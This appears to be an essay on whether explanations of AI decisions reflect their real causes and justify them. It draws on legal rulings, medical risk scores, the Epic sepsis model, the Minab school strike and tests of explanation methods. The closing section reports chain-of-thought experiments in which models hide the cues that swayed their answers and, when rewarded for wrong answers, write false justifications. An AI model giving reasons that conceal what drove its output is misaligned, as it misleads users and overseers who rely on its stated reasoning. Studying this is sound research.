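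This is also a problem for justifiable AI. One of Kozlovski's examples is the choice between an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain and a shorter life without pain. If Dave's choice were similar, a persuasive argument for palliative care could mislead him even if every sentence were true, because the argument for chemotherapy might be equally good. If Chang is right, the argument for palliative care could also discourage him from making a commitment that only he can make. The reasons could still rule out a useless third treatment. A good justification would then show that palliative care was one of the acceptable options and that Dave had chosen it himself.

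### Whether the demand is a double standard

People often misreport their own reasons, so it may seem unfair to expect more of AI systems. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people looked at two photographs and chose which face they found more attractive. The experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Philosophers including Cameron Buckner and John Zerilli have used such findings to argue that human decisions are as opaque as those of AI systems. According to this argument, people usually accept simple, after-the-fact reasons from each other, so they should accept them from AI too.

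Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that stating a reason can change what a person does next. If a manager rejects an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent. To avoid this, people tend to bring their later decisions into line with the reasons they have given. So a reason that played no part in the first decision can become a cause of later ones.

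Follow-up experiments give this some support. When Johansson and colleagues showed people the same pairs of faces again, the deceived participants kept choosing the face they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. Strandberg and colleagues misled people about their own political opinions, and many adopted the false opinion. The change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

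The explanation systems that Peters discusses have no such effect. A typical system fits a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one and lists the factors that seem to matter, but it cannot change the complicated model. If a model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and an explanation system attributes its predictions to age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. A judge who gave age as her reason, by contrast, might start to decide by age.

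Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of AI systems, which is enough to refute the claim that they never are. It is less clear how often this happens in professional life, since the experiments concern faces and political opinions. Part of Peters's evidence that people usually keep to their reasons is that others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. But others may not notice the inconsistency, since few rejected applicants, for example, learn whom the manager hired instead.

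The effect also comes too late for the first person affected. If Herbert rejects April because of her race and says that she lacked experience, his later attention to experience may help other applicants, but his explanation to April is still false. Language models complicate this because they can write out reasons before they answer, and that text, unlike the output of a separate explanation system, may influence the answer. Whether it does in a particular case requires testing.

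The double-standard argument is a good reply to the demand for a complete causal account of every AI output, since no doctor or judge could give one for their own decisions. It is a weaker reply to the demand for some check on the reasons given, because people do check each other's reasons by asking further questions and comparing decisions in similar cases. If human explanations are often inaccurate, that may be a reason to check them more carefully too, at least when a decision could seriously harm someone.

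### What the law requires

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on an automated credit assessment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the assessment found the customer's finances inadequate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in such automated decisions. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula alone would not.

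The ruling requires a causal link, since a plausible argument that played no part in the assessment would not describe what Dun & Bradstreet did. It does not require an evidential link, because a company could meet the duty to explain by accurately describing a poor method. Still, the explanation is meant to help people contest a decision, and a customer might use it to show that the assessment was unreasonable.

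The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that this creates a paradox in medicine, where a doctor normally makes the final decision. The doctor's involvement is supposed to protect patients but may also weaken their claim to an explanation. The Court limited this problem somewhat in its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, which held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

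Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap, because it also applies when a person makes the decision using an AI system's output. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The system's role is how it affected the decision, which is a causal question. The "main elements" could include the reasons for the decision, but Article 86 does not require those reasons to be good, so it too requires a causal link but not an evidential one.

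In practice, people probably cannot rely on Article 86 until 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until that date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit and the administration of justice. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have kept the Act's original general application date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that classifies them as high-risk is among those postponed. Even once the postponed rules apply, systems already on the market will generally fall outside the Act unless their design changes significantly.

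Ankolekar describes the AI Act as giving patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, but Article 86 is narrower than that suggests. It applies to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage and health insurance pricing. Much medical AI is instead high-risk because it is a medical device or part of one, and Article 86 does not cover it on that ground.

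British medical law more clearly requires an evidential link. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes about the 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A patient needs this information to judge whether a treatment is right for her. The ruling does not require doctors to explain what caused them to recommend a treatment.

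Different duties arise after a patient is harmed. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) describes a hypothetical 58-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department feeling ill and mildly confused. An AI triage system rates her sepsis risk as low, so senior doctors see other patients first, and several hours later she goes into septic shock. The system gave great weight to a fast heart rate, which her beta-blockers had prevented. Nobody can find out why it discounted her confusion, and the company that sells it refuses to disclose how it works.

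The statutory duty of candour requires healthcare providers to tell such a patient truthfully what is known about the incident, which is mainly a requirement about causes. Ibrahim and Hudson think doctors should also be able to say which findings drove the output, what the reasoning was in medical terms, and how reliable the system is for patients like her. Their standard requires both links and goes beyond the legal duty, which they accept does not require certainty. A hospital that truthfully told the woman that nobody knew why the system had rated her low might well have complied with the law.

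## Breaks that begin outside the model

If the company behind that triage system had disclosed everything, and the woman's doctors could follow each step from her vital signs to her low score, they would have seen how the system discounted her confusion. They still would not have known how well the system works at their hospital, or whether patients with high scores do better when a doctor sees them sooner.

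People disagree about how much of the doubt about a decision would remain if everyone fully understood the model. Documented failures cannot show what share would remain, because researchers and reporters tend to study cases in which something went wrong. They do show that the share can be large, and that different sources of doubt call for different checks.

### Costs in place of needs

American health systems run care programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to help choose patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, with unusual access to its inputs, its outputs and the quantity it predicts.

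"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for a care management program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. Costs served as a proxy for needs, which are harder to measure. The choice looked reasonable because insurance claims record costs precisely and sicker people usually cost more. The predictions were also about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

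The same scores were a poor guide to health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score they also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues put down to some mixture of poverty, discrimination and distrust of the health system. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but because it predicted these lower costs accurately, it made sick Black patients look healthier than they were.

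Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the programme's cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors corrected little of this disparity when they made the final choice. The patients who entered the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

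Comparing the score with the best available measure of the real target, separately for groups whose circumstances differ, reveals a faulty proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new algorithms on the same records, changing only the outcome each predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. All three algorithms predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer looking only at overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one.

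Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer together replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and kept the rest of the method the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They hoped to build this experimental change into a later version of the product.

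*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional test of validity would have found the algorithm valid, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. That is true of a test that compares predictions with costs, but another fairly conventional test, which compared them with health, revealed the problem.

Anyone who learned that the model predicted costs might have guessed that it could misjudge patients' needs, and *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* now has reviewers ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. But tracing how the model turned insurance claims into a score would have added very little, because nothing was wrong with the score as a prediction of costs.

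### A diagnosis with 44 meanings

Even when a model's target has the right name, that name may cover several conditions. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, has a standard international definition known as KDIGO. It uses the patient's urine output and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. *A riddle, wrapped in a mystery, inside an enigma* (Pierce, Sterckx and Van Biesen, 2021) describes what happens when programmers turn this definition into software.

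The programmers need a baseline to judge a rise in creatinine against. They might use a test from before the patient came to hospital, the lowest result from the current stay, the last result before intensive care, the first result in intensive care, or an estimate calculated backwards. They can measure urine output hourly or as a 12-hour total. One systematic review found 44 different interpretations in publications on automated detection. 95% of studies ignored urine output because it is harder to get from electronic records than laboratory results are.

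These choices can change a diagnosis. One KDIGO criterion for acute kidney injury is a rise in creatinine to at least 1.5 times its baseline within a week. A patient might have a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dl today, 1.3 when she entered intensive care and 0.9 in a test a few days earlier, and meet none of the other criteria. She has acute kidney injury if the software uses the earlier test as the baseline, because the ratio is 1.5/0.9 = 1.67, but not if it uses the test from intensive care, which gives a ratio of 1.5/1.3 = 1.15.

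Pierce and colleagues call this a semantic black box because a doctor who receives the alert can rarely find out which version of the condition it refers to. The resulting harms are foreseeable, though they are not counted here. The doctor may give fluids, which can be disastrous if something else has reduced the patient's urine output, or withhold a necessary drug because it can damage the kidneys.

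Pierce and colleagues accept that the ambiguity is older than the software. Doctors have always used loose terms, and KDIGO made its definition broad on purpose. But a doctor who knows the patient can interpret a borderline result, and her mistakes affect only her own patients, whereas one algorithm can repeat the same interpretation for thousands of patients in hundreds of hospitals.

To check how much diagnoses depend on the supplier's definition, a hospital can ask for the exact definition, run several reasonable alternatives on the same records and count the patients whose diagnosis changes. If the definition is written into the program, reading the code would reveal it. But if the model learned from records that somebody else labelled, the labellers made the choice, and even a complete account of the model's weights may not show what they meant.

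### One sepsis model in many hospitals

A model can also fail because a hospital's patients or practices differ from those in the model's training data. The most thoroughly studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the electronic health records supplier Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of American hospitals adopted. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

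In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), researchers tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* gives the range on Epic's fact sheet as 0.76 to 0.83. MedCity News (2021) adds that the model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients. (It also reports that the model classified 63% of patients correctly, which misreads the AUC, a measure of ranking.)

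At least two things besides a change of population contributed to the drop. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan group considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected those suspicions.

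Comparisons between hospitals are more informative. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that this first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in external tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found the same pattern in several of Epic's tools, which performed worse and less consistently than the company had reported.

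In 2022, Epic released a second version, a different kind of model that hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that it was trained using a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had each adjusted it first. Because they used the same definition and methods at every site, their results isolate the differences between places better than the earlier studies do.

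| Health system | AUC | Cut-off score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did less well at Michigan and Oregon, which treat more complicated patients and see more sepsis that begins during a hospital stay. A good average is not enough, because a cut-off chosen at one hospital may miss many cases at another. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's cut-off of 37, even though both hospitals were using the same product.

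Two features of the study probably make the model look better than it is. The model cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before they had one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The definition of sepsis also depends partly on what doctors do, because it counts an infection as suspected when they order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, which would make the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring, although doctors had already been receiving alerts from the old version.

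The remedy is local validation. Before relying on the model, a hospital should test it on its own recent patients, using a definition of sepsis that its doctors accept, and repeat the test when patients, practices or the model change. Epic kept the first version secret, although it was a logistic regression, a type of model that people can read. Publishing it would have helped somewhat by exposing its reliance on antibiotic orders, but nobody could have worked out from its weights how well it would perform in Michigan. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

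### High risk and large benefit

The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but even there, good ranking does not show that acting on its alerts saves lives. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not set out to measure this. A prediction describes what will probably happen under current care, but making a decision requires knowing what difference an action would make. The pneumonia models could not predict the effect of treating patients at home because their records included no such patients.

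The care programmes that Obermeyer and colleagues studied depend on a similar step. Choosing the patients who would benefit most is a causal problem, but health systems turn it into a prediction problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. That assumption could be wrong. Suppose the programme cuts the share of very ill patients who need emergency care next year from 40% to 38%, and the share of moderately ill patients who need it from 20% to 10%. Allocating places by a perfectly accurate risk score would give them all to the very ill patients and prevent 2 emergencies per 100 places, whereas giving them to the moderately ill patients would prevent 10.

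There is some evidence that the patients at highest risk are not always those who benefit most from the real programmes. The programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. So a patient may have high costs that no nurse could reduce. In the retraining experiment, the 3% of patients with the highest predicted *total* costs accounted for 18.7% of spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. When the algorithm predicted emergency and hospital spending directly, its top 3% accounted for 21.5% of that spending.

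The gap is modest, and Obermeyer and colleagues say that experts widely consider the programmes effective, so the example documents an untested assumption rather than a proven failure. The repair left that assumption untested. The 84% reduction means that the new scores matched patients' illnesses more closely, but this is not yet evidence that the right patients would gain more from the programme.

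To test the assumption, a health system could choose by lottery among patients with similar scores, then compare outcomes for those who get a place and those who do not. If the difference in outcomes grows as scores rise, the score is a good guide to who benefits. Because places are scarce anyway, a lottery would deprive fewer people of care than most medical trials do. Inspecting the model could not replace the lottery, because each patient's record shows what happened under only one of the two choices.

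### When a 15% risk is enough

A hospital that knows both the risk and the effect of acting still has to decide how high the risk must be before it acts. That threshold depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do.

Let *p* be the risk that a patient will come to harm, *C* the cost of acting when it was unnecessary, and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning a failure to act when it was necessary. For simplicity, assume that acting always averts the harm and that correct decisions cost nothing. If the doctor acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, because the action is wasted on patients who would have been fine. If she waits, it is *pM*. Acting is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

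*p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*).

Suppose the risk is 15% and *C* = 1. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless action, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%, so the doctor should act. The expected loss is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 for waiting and 0.85 for acting. If a miss is only three times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3) = 25%, so the doctor should wait. The expected loss from waiting falls to 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, while the loss from acting is still 0.85. The same accurate score supports opposite decisions depending on how bad a miss is, and nothing inside the model could show which decision is right.

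The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that acting averts the harm. If treatment works for only a third of the patients who need it, acting saves a third of *M* on average. With *M* = 9, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 3) = 25%, and a 15% risk no longer justifies treatment. If the treatment never works, no risk is high enough to justify it. The formula therefore combines evidence about effects with judgements about values, and an error in either can reverse the decision.

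Alerts imply such judgements even if nobody made them deliberately. At the cut-offs in the sepsis study, a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours before a case of sepsis. At 35, there are 34 false alarms for every useful alert, so responding to all of them is worthwhile on average only if missing a case is more than 34 times as bad as responding needlessly. That is easily true if the response is a brief look by a nurse, but it might not be if the response is a course of powerful antibiotics. Many of the alerts concern the same patients, because the model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes, so silencing repeats reduces the burden. The researchers chose 60% as a common benchmark for comparing sites and did not propose it as the right balance for any hospital.

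In *CURE-AI*, Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026) propose multiplying a system's uncertainty by the clinical risk and handing the decision to a person if the result exceeds a threshold. Each hospital sets its own threshold and could set different ones for specialists and trainees. Four other rules govern when the system requests missing data, accepts natural variation instead of ordering more tests, respects or questions a clinical protocol, and waits until a trend becomes clear. The rule about missing data would suit the sepsis patients who have not yet had a blood count.

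CURE-AI is a conceptual design, and Zikos and colleagues do not intend its formulas for calculating actual uncertainty. Its thresholds can reflect values, but hospitals have to work out what those thresholds should be. It also responds only to uncertainty that the system can detect. If the cost algorithm's predictions had carried very little uncertainty, none of the five rules would have revealed that it was predicting the wrong thing.

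A simpler check is to write down *C* and *M* for the action, vary them across the range reasonable people would accept, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the score alone cannot justify the decision, and the hospital should ask its patients and staff how bad they think a miss would be.

### The school in Minab

In large organisations, many people who neither built an AI system nor make the final decision still handle its output. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) call some of these people integrators. Their job is to fit an AI system into an existing organisation, which includes telling developers what users need and teaching users what the output means. Writing about decisions to go to war, Müller and colleagues argue that people overlook integrators because they tend to blame failures on either design faults or user errors.

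Codes can also fail because of how people use them. In 1942, Japanese forces kept reusing the same codeword for Midway, which helped American codebreakers work out that Japan planned to attack the island. The mathematics behind most types of code is robust, and in this case better training and procedures would have protected the message.

The best-documented recent case is the US missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, built by the contractor Palantir, which combines satellite images with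 other intelligence and uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall had separated the school from the compound since sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the main US target database still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to that database. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so these details come from officials who described it to reporters.

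Several procedures could have caught the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials say reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the last day or two before the strike, and could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. US doctrine also includes optional target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone took either step. Reviewers would have been under great pressure, since the US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* lists the compressed timetable among the failures that investigators identified.

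Albergotti's sources blame people rather than AI. They suggest that AI might have prevented the strike, because even an internet search would have turned up the school. Nobody has shown that Maven misidentified the building. But "human or AI" is a poor way to divide the blame, because the analyst did notice the school and the correction never reached the people choosing targets. Maven also helped set the pace at which reviewers had to work. The break began in the data, and the procedures around the system failed to correct it.

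Someone who understood every step of Maven's processing could have found no fault in it and still approved the strike, because the database wrongly listed the site as military. A legal justification drafted from the database would have summarized that record accurately and repeated the error.

The remedy depends on the system's role. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that critics should specify which system they mean and whether it advises, recommends or acts. Better image recognition would help identify tanks in new drone footage. At Minab, where the target came from a list people compiled over many years, the more obvious remedy was to connect the databases. Investigators could test such connections by entering a harmless correction in each tool that analysts use and checking whether it reaches the person who approves strikes. They could also compare a random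 sample of listed targets with current images.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that introducing Maven's AI targeting reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in civilian deaths after its introduction would not by itself show that AI caused the increase, since wars differ in scale and in how close targets are to civilians.

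Civilian institutions have similar problems. In *Automated uncertainty*, Almada (2023) argues that AI in public administration creates uncertainty about the structure of decision-making as well as about the facts, and that the usual legal remedies for factual uncertainty do not fully address the structural kind.

In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) proposes assessing people and machines together by how well they fit their environment. *Representational fit* is whether the combination makes the battlefield easier to understand. *Inferential fit* is whether it helps people form plausible explanations of what they observe, and *adaptive fit* is whether feedback improves their decisions over time. At Minab, representational fit failed because the record no longer matched the site, and adaptive fit failed because the analyst's note changed nothing.

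Pfaff wants new measures because past reliability is a weak guide when a system produces plans or forecasts of an enemy's intentions. Soldiers can look at an image to check whether a classifier has found a tank, but they cannot check in advance whether a plan will work. Even afterwards, a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have worked by coincidence. This is a serious problem for the view that tested accuracy is enough. It has less bearing on Minab, where anyone with a recent photograph could have checked the facts about the building. Adaptive fit has a similar problem, since judging whether feedback has improved decisions requires a way to tell which decisions were good.

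### Writing the argument out

Each of these breaks lies in a step that somebody took for granted. One way to find such steps is to write them down. Engineers in safety-critical industries use structured assurance arguments, which set out a claim, the evidence for it and the reason the evidence supports the claim. The reason plays the part of Toulmin's warrant. An assurance argument for the care programme might have looked like this:

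| Claim | Evidence | Reason the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The score predicts next year's costs | Predicted and actual costs agree for Black and White patients | The comparison tests the claim directly |
| Patients with the highest scores have the greatest needs | The score predicts costs | Sicker patients cost more |
| These patients will benefit most from the programme | They have the greatest needs | Benefit rises with need |
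| The hospital should offer them the places | They will benefit most | Places should go where they do the most good |

All the statistical evidence is in the top row. The claim about needs rests on a generalisation testable by comparing the health of patients with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The claim about benefit rests only on an assumption, and a reviewer might ask for a trial. The last row contains a value judgement, and a hospital would disagree with it if it preferred to help its sickest patients even when they gain less.

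The format does not guarantee that anyone will object. "Sicker patients cost more" is true on average, and a busy reviewer could easily accept it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term *felicitous falsehood* for a simplification that is not strictly true but is true enough for the purpose. Treating costs as needs may be good enough for an insurer planning next year's budget, but it was not good enough for choosing which patients should get a nurse. Barrett and colleagues recommend searching for these simplifications and asking whether each is good enough for the decision at hand.

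They also warn that an assurance argument can stop reflecting anyone's understanding of the system. Writing a good one used to be evidence that its authors understood the system. Now people work under more time pressure, and AI can generate a coherent-looking document that nobody has thought through. The table may therefore be complete even though no one has seriously questioned the third column.

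As a remedy, Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to state what they understand, what they do not, and whether the gaps matter. Tests would then show whether the decision-makers can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues developed this method for decisions about deploying advanced AI and tried it on two scenarios, one about an imaginary robotics company. Working through the method led them to change the safety argument and the design of the system. They have not yet given the tests to real decision-makers, so it is not known whether the tests can distinguish a person who understands an argument from one who has only prepared for questions about it.

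An argument also cannot include facts that its authors cannot find. An assurance argument for the Minab strike would have needed the claim that the target record was up to date. Its authors would not have seen the analyst's note, which was in another system. But they would have had to say how old their evidence was, and the satellite imagery was seven years old, according to the *New York Times*, as reported by The Decoder.

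## Whether the reasons a model gives are the reasons for its output

The error at Minab was about a building, but an explanation can also be wrong about the system itself. A doctor might read that a patient's risk score is high because of low blood oxygen. The reason may make medical sense to the doctor, even if oxygen had nothing to do with the score.

### How a heat map and a ranking are made

If a network gives a chest X-ray a 70% chance of showing pneumonia, the simplest heat maps colour each pixel by how much a slight change to it would alter that figure. A pixel gets a strong colour if brightening it would raise the figure to 70.4%, and hardly any if brightening it would raise the figure only to 70.01%. Other methods cover patches of the image and run the network again to see how the figure changes.

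When the input is a list of findings, the usual explanation is a ranking of them. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for producing one. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. SHAP uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the findings in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output.

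These methods can give different answers even when each is applied correctly. Suppose a model starts everyone at a 10% risk, adds 15 points for patients over 80, and adds 40 points for fast breathing, low blood oxygen or both. A patient of 84 with both findings scores 65%. If a program removes the findings one at a time, neither seems to matter, because the other keeps the 40 points in place. SHAP gives each finding 20 points, because a finding adds 40 when it comes before the other and nothing when it comes after. LIME's answer depends on how it weights the altered copies, and the table assumes that a copy's weight halves with each item removed.

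| Method | Age over 80 | Fast breathing | Low oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one item at a time | 15 points | 0 | 0 |
| LIME | 15 points | 13 points | 13 points |
| SHAP | 15 points | 20 points | 20 points |

LIME ranks age first and SHAP ranks it last. The methods measure slightly different things about the same output, but a doctor who sees only one ranking cannot know that.

### Testing an explanation

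*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes two requirements for trusting such explanations. First, different methods with the same goal should agree about a given output, but not when the outputs or models they explain are very different. Second, each method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases.

Popular methods for explaining a model's output often fail. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed. In another test, most kinds of heat map looked strikingly similar for trained networks and for networks of the same design whose weights were still random. A map that barely changes when the network has learned nothing is poor evidence of what the trained network learned. Several kinds of heat map also changed when researchers shifted all the input values by a constant in a way that left the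 network's prediction identical.

An explanation that passes these tests may still be wrong. LIME and SHAP usually run the model on altered patient records, some describing patients who could not exist, so both methods can make the same error. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not ensure correctness, and that there is usually no known right answer to compare an explanation with. Researchers can create one by building a model whose rule they know, like the one in the table, and then check whether a method recovers that rule. Schuster and Boge leave it to future experiments to determine how well passing the consistency tests predicts success on such models.

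### The defence of post-hoc explanation

Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that critics demand too much of explanations of neural networks. Scientists often learn from simplified models, so these explanations can be useful without being completely true, provided that people acknowledge the simplifications and test what the explanations suggest. Oh calls this condition bounded factivity.

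His main example is a study by Klein and colleagues (2024), who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in stained sections of human pancreas. Explanation methods indicated that the best network relied on nerve structures and two less-studied kinds of hormone-producing cell, rather than on the insulin-making beta cells that most research on the disease has emphasised. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured how far fat cells were from the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, and found that the distance was shorter in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

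This is good evidence that post-hoc explanations can suggest things worth investigating, but much weaker evidence that they are faithful, because the measured distances would still be valid even if the heat maps had misrepresented the network. A doctor treating one patient cannot run a follow-up study, but she can at least look at the part of the X-ray that a map highlights.

Oh also replies to Cynthia Rudin, who thinks people should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Oh argues that a readable model is itself a simplification of the world, so anyone who accepts it should also be willing to accept a simplified explanation of an opaque model. But a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model as well as the patient, which matters for decisions. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death was misleading about treatment at home, but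 it accurately described how the rule-based model reached its output.

The defence is strongest for explanations designed for a particular question. Oh cites Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), who proved that widely used general-purpose rankings can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a network behaves. They also found that methods tailored to a specific task could do much better. Oh limits his argument to models trained for scientific prediction and leaves out systems that generate text.

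### Adding a cue that should not matter

A language model can write out its reasons before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the trace can help produce the answer, but it may also leave out the factors that actually determined that answer.

The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
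2. They ask again with a cue added that points to another option, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. They select the cases in which the model switched to the option in the cue.
4. They check whether the written reasons in those cases mention the cue.

The disclosure rate is the share of answers changed by the cue whose rationales mention the cue. Suppose the professor's opinion changes 40 answers out of 100, and 10 of those 40 rationales mention the professor. The disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25%. Rationales for the other 60 questions do not count, even if they mention the professor. A few answers may have changed by chance. If 4 of the 40 would have switched to C without the cue, and none of those 4 rationales mentions the professor, the corrected rate is 10/36, or about 28%.

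Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023. They biased models with, for example, sample questions whose correct answers were always in the same position, and found that such biases changed the models' answers without being mentioned in their written reasons. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In another experiment, they trained models with rewards for choosing wrong answers that matched the cues. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the cue.

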